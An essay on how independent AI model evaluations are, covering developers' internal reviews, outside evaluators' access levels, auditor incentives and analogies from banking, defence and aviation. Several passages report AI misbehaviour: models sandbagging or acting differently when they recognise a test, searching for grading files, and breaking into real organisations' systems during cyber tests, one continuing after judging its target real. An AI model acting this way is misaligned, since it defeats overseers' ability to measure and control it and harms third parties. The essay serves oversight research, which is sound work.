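OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from closed research to internal deployment, and again before external release. Reviewing a model before staff use it is better than reviewing it only before launch, because a model can cause harm inside the company. But the company says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, so it is unclear when either has to be involved.

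The decisions also depend heavily on judgement. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, OpenAI combines test results with other evidence in a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI says it has treated models as dangerous when it could not rule out that they were. It also promises to record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Such a record would help an auditor, but the people who want to release a model can influence both the judgement and the written reasons for it.

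A company can also reorganise its internal evaluators without outside approval. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company announced in August that it was rewriting its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

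Anthropic has published a more detailed procedure in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company's experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can continue. They don't have to send the report to the board or to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint and remove some of the directors, until they have approved it. The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers would create similar risks anyway.

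Anthropic also promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, any of whom could object if the public version left out something important. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company says it will protect them from retaliation. At least one director receives any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. This matters because the Officer has potentially conflicting duties, including approving releases, interpreting the policy and handling complaints about breaches.

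Anthropic's record suggests that internal review can find faults outsiders would probably miss. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that teams would not have to rush. The change may have been sensible, but Anthropic was able to relax a deadline that it had missed.

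Anthropic changed a much larger commitment in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new policy depends partly on what competitors do. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the right to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers.

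Google DeepMind separates some of its testers from the people who develop its models. Business Standard reports that the company uses automated tests and specialist teams that try to get round a model's safeguards. According to the company's model cards for Gemini, these specialists work outside the development team, which receives their general findings. For some tests, the company keeps the prompts from the developers so that they can't train the model to pass. Internal councils then review the evidence. These arrangements limit the developers' influence over the tests more than they limit senior management's influence over the testers.

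### Auditing the evaluators

An internal auditor mainly checks whether the company's evaluations and other controls can be trusted, rather than testing models. If evaluators report that a model refused 99 per cent of dangerous requests, the auditor might ask who chose the requests and search the logs for tests missing from the report. An auditor with full access to the logs could expose selective reporting that customers can't see.

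In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that internal auditors would help fill gaps in what boards know. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on information from managers, who may tell them what they want to hear. Internal auditors report to the board rather than to those managers. In a company with both roles, the chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the head of audit reports how far the board can trust that assessment.

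Schuett wants auditors to ask why a developer skipped certain tests and whether staff played down alarming results. They could attend meetings and interview employees to find out whether the company is following its safety framework or merely ticking boxes. They could also take complaints from engineers afraid to approach their managers. He acknowledges that audits could delay releases, that senior managers might gain influence over the auditors, and that few people understand both AI and auditing.

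*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies a three-part risk management scheme, which includes internal audit, to AI companies. Research and product teams manage the risks of their own work. Specialists in areas such as law, security and risk advise these teams and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. A dedicated team that tests models for danger would usually belong with the specialists, so the auditors should check its work.

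The scheme is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who knew the scheme said their organisations used it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. In one survey of 37 heads of audit in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but this does not show that accidents fell. Critics say that risk specialists can adopt the attitudes of the profit-seekers they work beside. They also warn that when several groups share responsibility for a risk, each may leave it to the others.

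*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how often audits should take place and what they should inspect. Developers release major models about every 110 days, so a company with annual audits could release three models between audits. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they go out of date quickly. Decision rules and reporting lines change more slowly, so audits of them stay useful longer. Gomez and colleagues favour combining different kinds of audit at different intervals.

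They also see advantages in an internal head of audit who hires outside specialists. The head can reduce the risk of leaks by giving each specialist only the access they need, and the outsiders bring skills and credibility that employees may lack. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have a reason to consider this, because the code requires them to make someone responsible for checking how they manage the most serious risks and reporting to the board, but lets them choose who does the work.

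### Banks, weapons and aircraft

Banks have long used statistical models to price loans and estimate losses, and the people who build these models want their employers to use them. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, issued guidance (SR 11-7) that asked banks to have models validated by people who had not developed them, did not use them and had no stake in their approval. Binette and Reiter (2024) cite the guidance in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, where they argue for treating evaluation as a discipline separate from model development, partly to avoid conflicts of interest.

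Under SR 11-7, reviewers needed the right incentives, enough expertise and enough influence to get models changed; a separate reporting line alone did not prove they were independent. Developers could do some of the validation themselves if an independent person examined their work. An AI company could likewise let its engineers run tests that need deep knowledge of the model, while someone independent checks the design and the results.

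JPMorgan Chase's loss of more than $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012 shows how pressure can undermine this kind of separation. The bank's own inquiry found that a new model, which its separate review group had approved, roughly halved the measured risk of the trades, partly because of a spreadsheet error. The inquiry also found some evidence that the group had hurried its work under pressure from the trading unit and had been more willing to overlook flaws. The public rarely hears about bad models that reviewers stop, so this one failure doesn't show that independent validation is useless.

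The Pentagon's test office has stronger protection. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, amid doubts about whether the armed services were testing their own weapons realistically. The Director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. A major weapon normally can't enter full production until the Director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective in combat. The Director can't veto production, but an unfavourable report is hard for the department to hide from Congress, which funds the weapon.

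Congress's audit office reviewed 13 weapons programmes in 1997 and concluded that the Director's oversight had made testing more thorough and realistic. It considered the office's independence and its right to report to Congress essential. However, the Secretary of Defense still controls much of the office's capacity. In May 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half the previous number. He said this would remove redundant work and save more than $300 million a year. The Director kept the right to report to Congress but had far fewer staff to gather evidence for those reports.

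Boeing is a closer comparison with AI because its own employees checked its aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, authorised some Boeing employees to approve parts of designs on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor data.

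A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that, in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake in a simulator, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. Several authorised employees knew this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. Boeing's engineers had the deep knowledge that makes internal evaluation attractive, but the regulator did not benefit from it.

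Congress kept delegation but changed its rules in December 2020. The new law prohibited managers at makers of large aircraft from interfering with authorised employees, required the FAA to approve these employees' appointments, and gave the employees better access to FAA staff. It also restricted the FAA's power to delegate decisions about new safety-critical features. In 2024, an expert panel set up under the law reported that Boeing's reforms had reduced the opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate when they set salaries or ranked employees for furloughs.

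### When the advantages outweigh the pressure

Evaluators in all three industries could get support from an authority outside their organisation, but employers could still influence their work through pay, staffing or deadlines. AI evaluators who answer only to executives and a company board are more exposed to this pressure. Their deep knowledge may outweigh the pressure when a finding leads to a quick repair, but not when it would cancel a profitable release.

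Suppose an internal team finds 80 per cent of faults and an outside evaluator finds 50 per cent. The outside evaluator reports 90 per cent of the faults it finds, whatever the consequences for the developer. The internal team reports 90 per cent of the faults it finds that would not stop a launch, but only 40 per cent of those that would.

| Kind of fault | Found and reported by the internal team | Found and reported by the outsider |
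|---|---|---|
| Cheap to repair | 72% | 45% |
| Would stop the launch | 32% | 45% |

In this example, the internal team is better if it reports more than about 56 per cent of the faults it finds. A board could raise the share it reports by controlling the evaluators' pay, budget and dismissal, as long as the directors hear from the evaluators directly and are willing to overrule the chief executive.

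## What outside evaluators can and cannot find out

Outside evaluators don't depend on the developer for promotions, but they usually know less about its models. Apollo Research accepts this but argues that detecting scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its overseers, takes different skills from developing models. An outside group can assemble people with those skills to examine several developers' models. An outsider's disadvantage is therefore larger for some dangers than for others, and also depends on how much access and time the developer allows.

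### What each kind of access can support

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to test it, since a developer can provide plenty of one but little of another. Auditors may also want to talk to the developer's staff. Each kind of access supports a different claim about safety.

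| Access | What the evaluator can do | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model with its safeguards on | Send requests and read the answers | The model refused the dangerous requests that the evaluator tried |
| Versions without safeguards | Measure what the model can do if someone gets past the safeguards | The evaluator couldn't get the model to do a dangerous task even without safeguards |
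| Model internals | Read or change the calculations inside the model, or train it further | The evaluator also found no sign of hidden abilities or faked good behaviour |
| Training data and records | Compare the developer's claims with what it did | The developer ran the tests it describes, on the model it released |
| Staff | Ask what people noticed and how they made decisions | The developer follows its own safety rules in practice |

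An evaluator who can only send queries to a model (black-box access) can prove that it is dangerous by finding one seriously harmful answer, but can't prove that it is safe. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests produce no harmful answer, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the 95 per cent confidence level. People who want a harmful answer also won't choose their requests at random. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

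A "helpful-only" version of a model lacks the training that teaches it to refuse. If the ordinary version won't explain how to grow a dangerous virus, testing the helpful-only version can show whether the model lacks the knowledge or was only refusing. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, can also help show this. Charnock and colleagues count both as black-box access because the evaluator still sees only what the model writes.

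Grey-box access lets an evaluator see some of what happens inside a model, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Each word is drawn according to these probabilities, so the model doesn't always give the same answer. Suppose it answers a one-word question about viruses correctly 60 per cent of the time. An evaluator who can only query the model would have to ask about 1,000 times to estimate that figure to within three percentage points, but one who can see the probabilities needs to ask only once. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, or further training, on the evaluator's own data, which can bring out abilities that safety training had hidden but not removed.

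White-box access also lets evaluators see all of the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and its gradients, which show how small changes would affect that answer. Evaluators can use these to search systematically for requests that defeat the safeguards, or to look for internal signs of lying. According to Charnock and colleagues, such methods can uncover dangerous behaviour that queries miss. But they are not conclusive, because an internal signal that seems to indicate lying may also indicate something harmless.

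Training data affects how an evaluator should interpret a result. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which could draw a unicorn by writing code. This is less impressive if the model saw many similar drawings during training, which an outsider can't check without access to the data. They also point out that a developer could submit one version of a model for testing and release another. Giving every version a unique number would make this harder to hide, and would not reveal anything about the model's design.

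Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels: black-box access with minimal information (AL1), grey-box access with substantial information (AL2), and white-box access with comprehensive information (AL3). They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large improvements in ability, and AL3 for still larger ones or when the decision to release depends on the evaluation. But someone, usually the developer, has to judge how large the improvement is before outside evaluators have tested the model.

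### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The level depends on how much the auditors have to take on trust and how much of the company they examine.

| Level | What the audit involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system | A baseline for all developers of advanced models; equal to the best current practice |
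| AAL-2 | Auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out any deception by the company that would matter to their conclusions | Not yet feasible |

Even AAL-1 would be an advance for much of the industry, because most outside assessments use only public information and products. An AAL-1 auditor could confirm that a model refuses dangerous requests, but might never learn about an alarming test that the company didn't mention. AAL-4 auditors would have to establish that no such test exists, which is difficult. White-box access to one model would not be enough, because the evidence might be in an email or concern a different model.

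Audit conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that these can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They want every conclusion to include the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. A developer that replaced a classifier would then need a new check of its safeguards, though perhaps it would not need a new check of its board.

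### How far to trust a clean report

A simple example shows the trade-off between access and independence. Suppose a model is dangerous with probability 0.1. An insider detects the danger 90 per cent of the time but reports what it finds only with probability *r*. An outsider detects the danger 50 per cent of the time and always reports what it finds. Neither raises false alarms.

If the model is dangerous, the insider gives a warning with probability 0.9*r* and the outsider with probability 0.5. As in the earlier comparison, the insider is more useful only if *r* exceeds about 0.56. If *w* is the probability that a dangerous model leads to a warning, the remaining risk after a clean report is

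0.1(1 − w) / (0.1(1 − w) + 0.9)

| Source of the clean report | Chance of a warning if the model is dangerous | Risk after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluation | 0% | 10% |
| Insider who reports 40% of dangers found | 36% | 6.6% |
| Outsider | 50% | 5.3% |
| That insider and the outsider, working independently | 68% | 3.4% |
| Fully candid insider | 90% | 1.1% |

The public can't observe *r*, the share of the dangers it finds that an insider reports. A customer who trusts the insider completely will estimate the risk at 1.1 per cent, but if the insider reports only 40 per cent of the dangers it finds, the true risk is six times as high. Evidence that the insider's managers can't interfere would therefore be as useful to the customer as evidence that its tests are good.

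Deeper access helps an outsider only if fear of upsetting the developer doesn't make it too cautious about reporting dangers. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that "you have to stay on their good side". Suppose better access raises the outsider's detection rate from 50 to 80 per cent, but the developer can withdraw that access at any time. The evaluation improves only if the outsider reports more than 62.5 per cent of the dangers it finds. If it reports only half, the risk after a clean report rises to 6.3 per cent, so the evaluation is worse than it was with less access.

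The same problem arises when an evaluator controls the test but not the resources needed to run it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government institutes. None of the evaluators who designed their own work but did not control the computing power, data, funding or model access it needed had more than partial independence. The study classified who controlled what from published documents, so it doesn't show how often this dependence changed a finding.

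Poor access can also cause false alarms, which the example leaves out. If the outsider wrongly judged one safe model in ten to be unsafe, only 36 per cent of its warnings would be correct. A developer would then have good reason to doubt the warnings, in addition to its commercial motive. More time to repeat surprising tests and more information about the model would help reduce both false alarms and missed risks.

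### When rivals test each other

A competing developer has much of an insider's expertise and no stake in the launch. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some outer safeguards relaxed. They published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with harmful requests, while o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's models. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in tests for false statements, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more mistakes.

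The exercise showed that rivals can work together and publish unflattering results about each other. But it came too late to affect the release of these models, and neither company gave the other access to its training records. Each company could also gain customers by exaggerating the other's faults, but may prefer to be lenient because the other is about to report on it. Testing unreleased models this way would be harder, because a developer would have to show a competitor what it was about to sell.

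### Short tests of unfinished models

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026 took 15 business days. Irregular, a contractor that tests models' hacking abilities, typically completes a set of tests that includes thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

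Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to test models. Several groups may also have to share one connection to the model that accepts a limited number of requests. At 60 requests a minute, asking 200 questions 1,000 times each would take more than two days of continuous use, or nearly a week if three groups shared the connection equally. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new tests, build special tools or repeat tests that failed. Even white-box access is of limited use when evaluators have so little time.

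Longer tests can delay a release. To finish on time, evaluators have to start with an earlier checkpoint, which the developer may change substantially before release. A long test of an early checkpoint can miss risks that later changes introduce, while a short test of the final model can miss risks that take longer to find. If the developer gave them access to both versions, evaluators could develop their methods on the early checkpoint and then repeat the most important tests on the final one.

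Testing shortly before release can also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model (one with aims its makers didn't intend) could cause harm during training or internal tests. Two incidents in 2026 partly support his argument. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes how an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to outside systems during a test in January. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during another test. Both incidents caused harm before release, though the first resulted from a badly configured test rather than a model with aims of its own.

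### Models that recognise a test

An evaluation also becomes less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) describes models that deliberately do badly on tests of ability (sandbagging) or appear more cooperative than they are. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that measured awareness rose from 1–2 per cent in an earlier model to 20.6 per cent in experimental models. Some models searched for the files that graded them. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. These last results are the most worrying because they suggest that recognising a test changes what a model does.

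Suppose a model behaves badly in 10 per cent of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fifth of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 8 per cent. If it recognises nine tenths, they will measure 1 per cent, and running more of the same tests won't correct the figure.

Apollo Research found little deception in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but was concerned that the model might have recognised the tests rather than been honest. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to deal with this problem. They could then look for internal signs that a model suspects a test, or suppress the suspicion and see whether its behaviour changes. The developer's staff can also compare test results with the model's behaviour in their daily work, which outsiders rarely see.

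### When a test causes harm

Hiring an outside company to run dangerous tests creates new ways for accidents to happen. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests that involved Irregular. The developers had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models' task was to break into simulated networks that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open, although the models had been told there was none.

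In one exercise, the invented target had the same name as a real website. The models mostly mistook real systems for part of the simulation. One Anthropic model continued even after concluding that its target was real, while a newer one stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions about the models from a few uncontrolled cases.

The accidents were rare and hard to spot. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. According to The Next Web, Anthropic didn't discover the January incident until August, and had to scan about 481 million transcripts to find all four.

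Anthropic and Irregular both missed chances to prevent the accidents. Anthropic says each could have checked the connections, monitored the tests as they ran and reviewed the records more thoroughly. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributes the problem to human error and time pressure. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible rule for a developer, because the developer decides who may handle a model without safeguards, but it doesn't excuse a contractor that runs the test environment.

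A developer and its contractor can each assume that the other has checked the internet connection, just as two evaluators who rely on each other can. The connection is easy to verify, unlike a tester's effort, so a contract can require a named person to check it before each test and keep a record.

Sharing a contractor also spreads mistakes and warnings. One fault at Irregular affected four competing developers, but once Anthropic had found it, Irregular could alert the others. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and OpenAI (2026) says Irregular notified it two days later. Google's incident occurred in May, but the company publicly confirmed it only in September, after a newspaper had reported it. Google said no announcement was necessary because its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

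Evaluators can also be reluctant to publish bad news about themselves. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes security experts complaining that Irregular's account of the incidents gave no total and left the causes unclear. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate accident that summer and published the number of incidents and the models involved. In its case, the internet access was deliberate, but the instructions didn't explain how the models could use it. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most evaluations around the end of September, after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring.

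Cutting off the internet completely would prevent many such accidents but make the tests less realistic, because real attackers use it. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular cut off access until it had a new way to contain the models. A model that seems harmless in a closed network may be more capable outside it, so evaluators have to report that limit with their results. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes voluntary US government guidance from October 2026, which recommends that operators let models reach only approved addresses, through a monitored gateway, and expect them to find any mistake in the setup.

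### Secrets on both sides

These accidents give developers another reason to be careful about whom they trust with an unprotected model. Bucknall and colleagues list several older reasons. Training a leading model costs at least tens of millions of dollars, so its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are worth stealing. Developers also want to protect improvements in model design, which have roughly halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. Privacy law can prevent them from sharing training data that includes customers' private information. Less respectably, they may also keep their data secret to avoid copyright claims.

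Even limited access to a model can reveal more than its developer intends. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can sometimes work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. An evaluator that works for several developers might also accidentally pass one company's methods to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time, often in the busy weeks before a launch.

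Evaluators have secrets too. Like Google DeepMind's internal testers, they may want to hide their test questions from the people who train the model. Tests about weapons or hacking may also contain information that governments don't want to share. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to keep private, and argue that current arrangements protect evaluators particularly badly.

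Other industries already use some of the solutions, such as confidentiality agreements, background checks, reading rooms, temporary accounts and logs of everything a visitor opens. A developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators use selected grey-box or white-box tools remotely. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine how to secure these remote evaluations. Charnock and colleagues think these measures can probably control the risks, although a confidentiality agreement that protects trade secrets could stop an evaluator from publishing a warning.

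A more technical solution is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer in which two parties can combine private material without showing it to each other. It runs only code that both have approved and produces a certificate proving this. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial by Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied biology questions. Anthropic could read the code that ran the test but not the questions, and the institute could not see the model's weights. Once set up, the test took less than two hours.

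However, the model was GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that anyone can download, and the biology questions were public too. The trial showed that a company and a government body could agree on a procedure and make it work, but it put no valuable secrets at risk. Beers and Toner say that the largest models would require significant engineering work.

OpenMined had earlier tried a simpler method with Dailymotion, a French video website. Researchers wrote their analysis code using invented data, and Dailymotion reviewed the code before running it on real records. The researchers never saw those records, but they found that the site's recommendations did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos. The method worked on a real company's private data, but the researchers used it to answer one narrow question about existing records, not to search a model for unknown dangers.

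Beers and Toner conclude that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse access. The pilots support a narrower conclusion, that these reasons are weak when an evaluator wants to run a fixed test with code both sides can approve. They are less informative about open-ended searches, in which the evaluator designs a new test after each strange answer and the developer would have to approve every step. In both pilots, the company could refuse any question.

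## How choosing and paying the evaluator affects its findings

A developer can limit what an outside evaluator learns by refusing access. If the developer also chooses and pays the evaluator, it can influence what the evaluator is willing to report. The same problem arises with company auditors, credit rating agencies and researchers who run drug trials, because many of them work for the organisations they examine.

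Letting a developer choose its evaluator can bias the result, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators each have an independent 30 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe. A developer that hires one of them at random has a 30 per cent chance of getting an undeserved clean report. If it can ask all three for a preliminary opinion and hire the one with the most favourable view, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent developers from choosing evaluators this way. They also want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships, and people who move between auditing and the AI industry to observe a waiting period.

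### Side deals between examiner and examined

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) studies organisations with three levels, such as an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker's task is sometimes easy and sometimes hard, and the owner can't tell which. The supervisor sometimes finds proof either way, which she can hide but not forge. If she hides proof that the task was easy, the owner pays the worker as if it had been hard, and the worker can share the extra money with her. Tirole concludes that such collusion can greatly reduce supervisors' effort and the information that reaches the top.

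To keep the supervisor honest, the owner has to offer her at least as much for the proof as the worker would offer her to hide it. If a fault would cost an AI developer $10 million in delays, a government that wants to hear about it might have to pay the evaluator $10 million for the report. The developer is less likely to offer cash than favours, such as another contract, early access to the next model or a job. If favours that cost the developer $10 million are worth only $4 million to the evaluator, a reward of $4 million is enough. Rules that make favours harder to give, such as a waiting period before an evaluator can join the developer, therefore lower the reward needed. So does reducing what the developer gains from silence, for example by making a short delay less expensive.

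Heavier fines for developers can make side deals with evaluators harder to prevent. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, study shareholders who use an auditor's reports to decide how to reward or punish a manager. Raising the punishment also raises the bribe the manager is willing to pay. If the fine for releasing a dangerous model rose from $10 million to $100 million, for example, a developer would pay up to ten times as much for an evaluator's silence. They find that maximum deterrence isn't the best policy, even if auditing is free and punishments are unlimited. But they also find that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose, so very small fines would not work either.

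*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* also compares internal auditors, who cost nothing extra but may collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but don't. The best contract may involve hiring external auditors at random. Suppose that hiding a fault is worth $1 million to a developer's managers and internal evaluators together, and that they would lose $5 million if an external audit exposed them. If an audit always finds hidden faults, a 20 per cent chance of one is enough to deter them. If each audit costs $2 million, auditing at that rate costs $0.4 million on average, instead of $2 million for auditing every time. An external auditor who finds only half of the hidden faults would have to audit twice as often, at an average cost of $0.8 million.

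Random audits would let an AI developer leave most of its evaluation to people who know the model well. The audits work only if the outside auditor can see enough to discover what the insiders left out, the developer can't choose the date, and whoever orders the audits goes through with them. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) study the case where someone who orders audits can't commit to them in advance. They find that an auditor may be completely useless if the auditor's independence is easy to compromise, and that even very severe penalties for fraud don't solve the problem.

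Preventing every side deal may also be too expensive. In Kofman and Lawarree (1996), *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, some auditors are honest and others aren't. The principal can't tell them apart, so she would have to reward all of them for refusing bribes. If five evaluators in a hundred would take a bribe, 95 per cent of the rewards would go to evaluators who would have refused anyway. The principal may prefer to accept some collusion, although this weakens deterrence. For AI, the choice depends on how much harm one false report could do. A government might tolerate a few dishonest reports about minor faults but not one about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

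### What an honest report costs

An evaluator may protect a client without a secret agreement, because it wants to be hired again. Suppose it earns $0.2 million a year in profit from one developer and counts each dollar due next year as worth 90 cents today. The developer's future business is then worth 0.2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = $1.8 million. If a bad report has a 50% chance of losing the client, issuing one costs the evaluator $0.9 million on average.

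To deter false reports, the expected penalty has to outweigh this loss. If 10 per cent of false reports are caught, the penalty has to reach $9 million, or 45 years' profit from the client. An evaluator with only $2 million couldn't pay that, so at least 45 per cent of its false reports would have to be caught to deter it. That would be difficult if the evidence that a report is false is a test the evaluator never ran.

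A ban from the market could replace the fine, but its effect depends on how many clients the evaluator has. An evaluator with ten such clients would lose $18 million of future business if it were caught. A 10 per cent chance of being caught makes the expected loss $1.8 million, which is more than the cost of honesty. With three clients, the expected loss is only $0.54 million, so the false report is still profitable. The break-even point in this example is five clients. Few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so a specialised evaluator may not have enough other clients for concern about its reputation to keep it honest.

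If an outside body picks next year's evaluator at random, an unfavourable report doesn't change the current evaluator's chance of being chosen again. The fee also has to be fixed in advance, or the developer could still reward a favourable report by paying more.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants likely to cause heavy pollution to submit annual reports from private auditors whom they choose and pay. The rules let the regulator disqualify dishonest auditors and barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors probably invented readings instead of taking them.

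Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for some plants. Their experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

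- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about these re-checks but not which plants the colleges would visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

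Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with about a fifth of the re-checked readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limits.

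The new system reduced false reports by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors. This is also evidence against the view that auditors are honest but have an unconscious bias that incentives can't change.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, as was the 2.7 percentage point rise in the share of readings within the legal limits.

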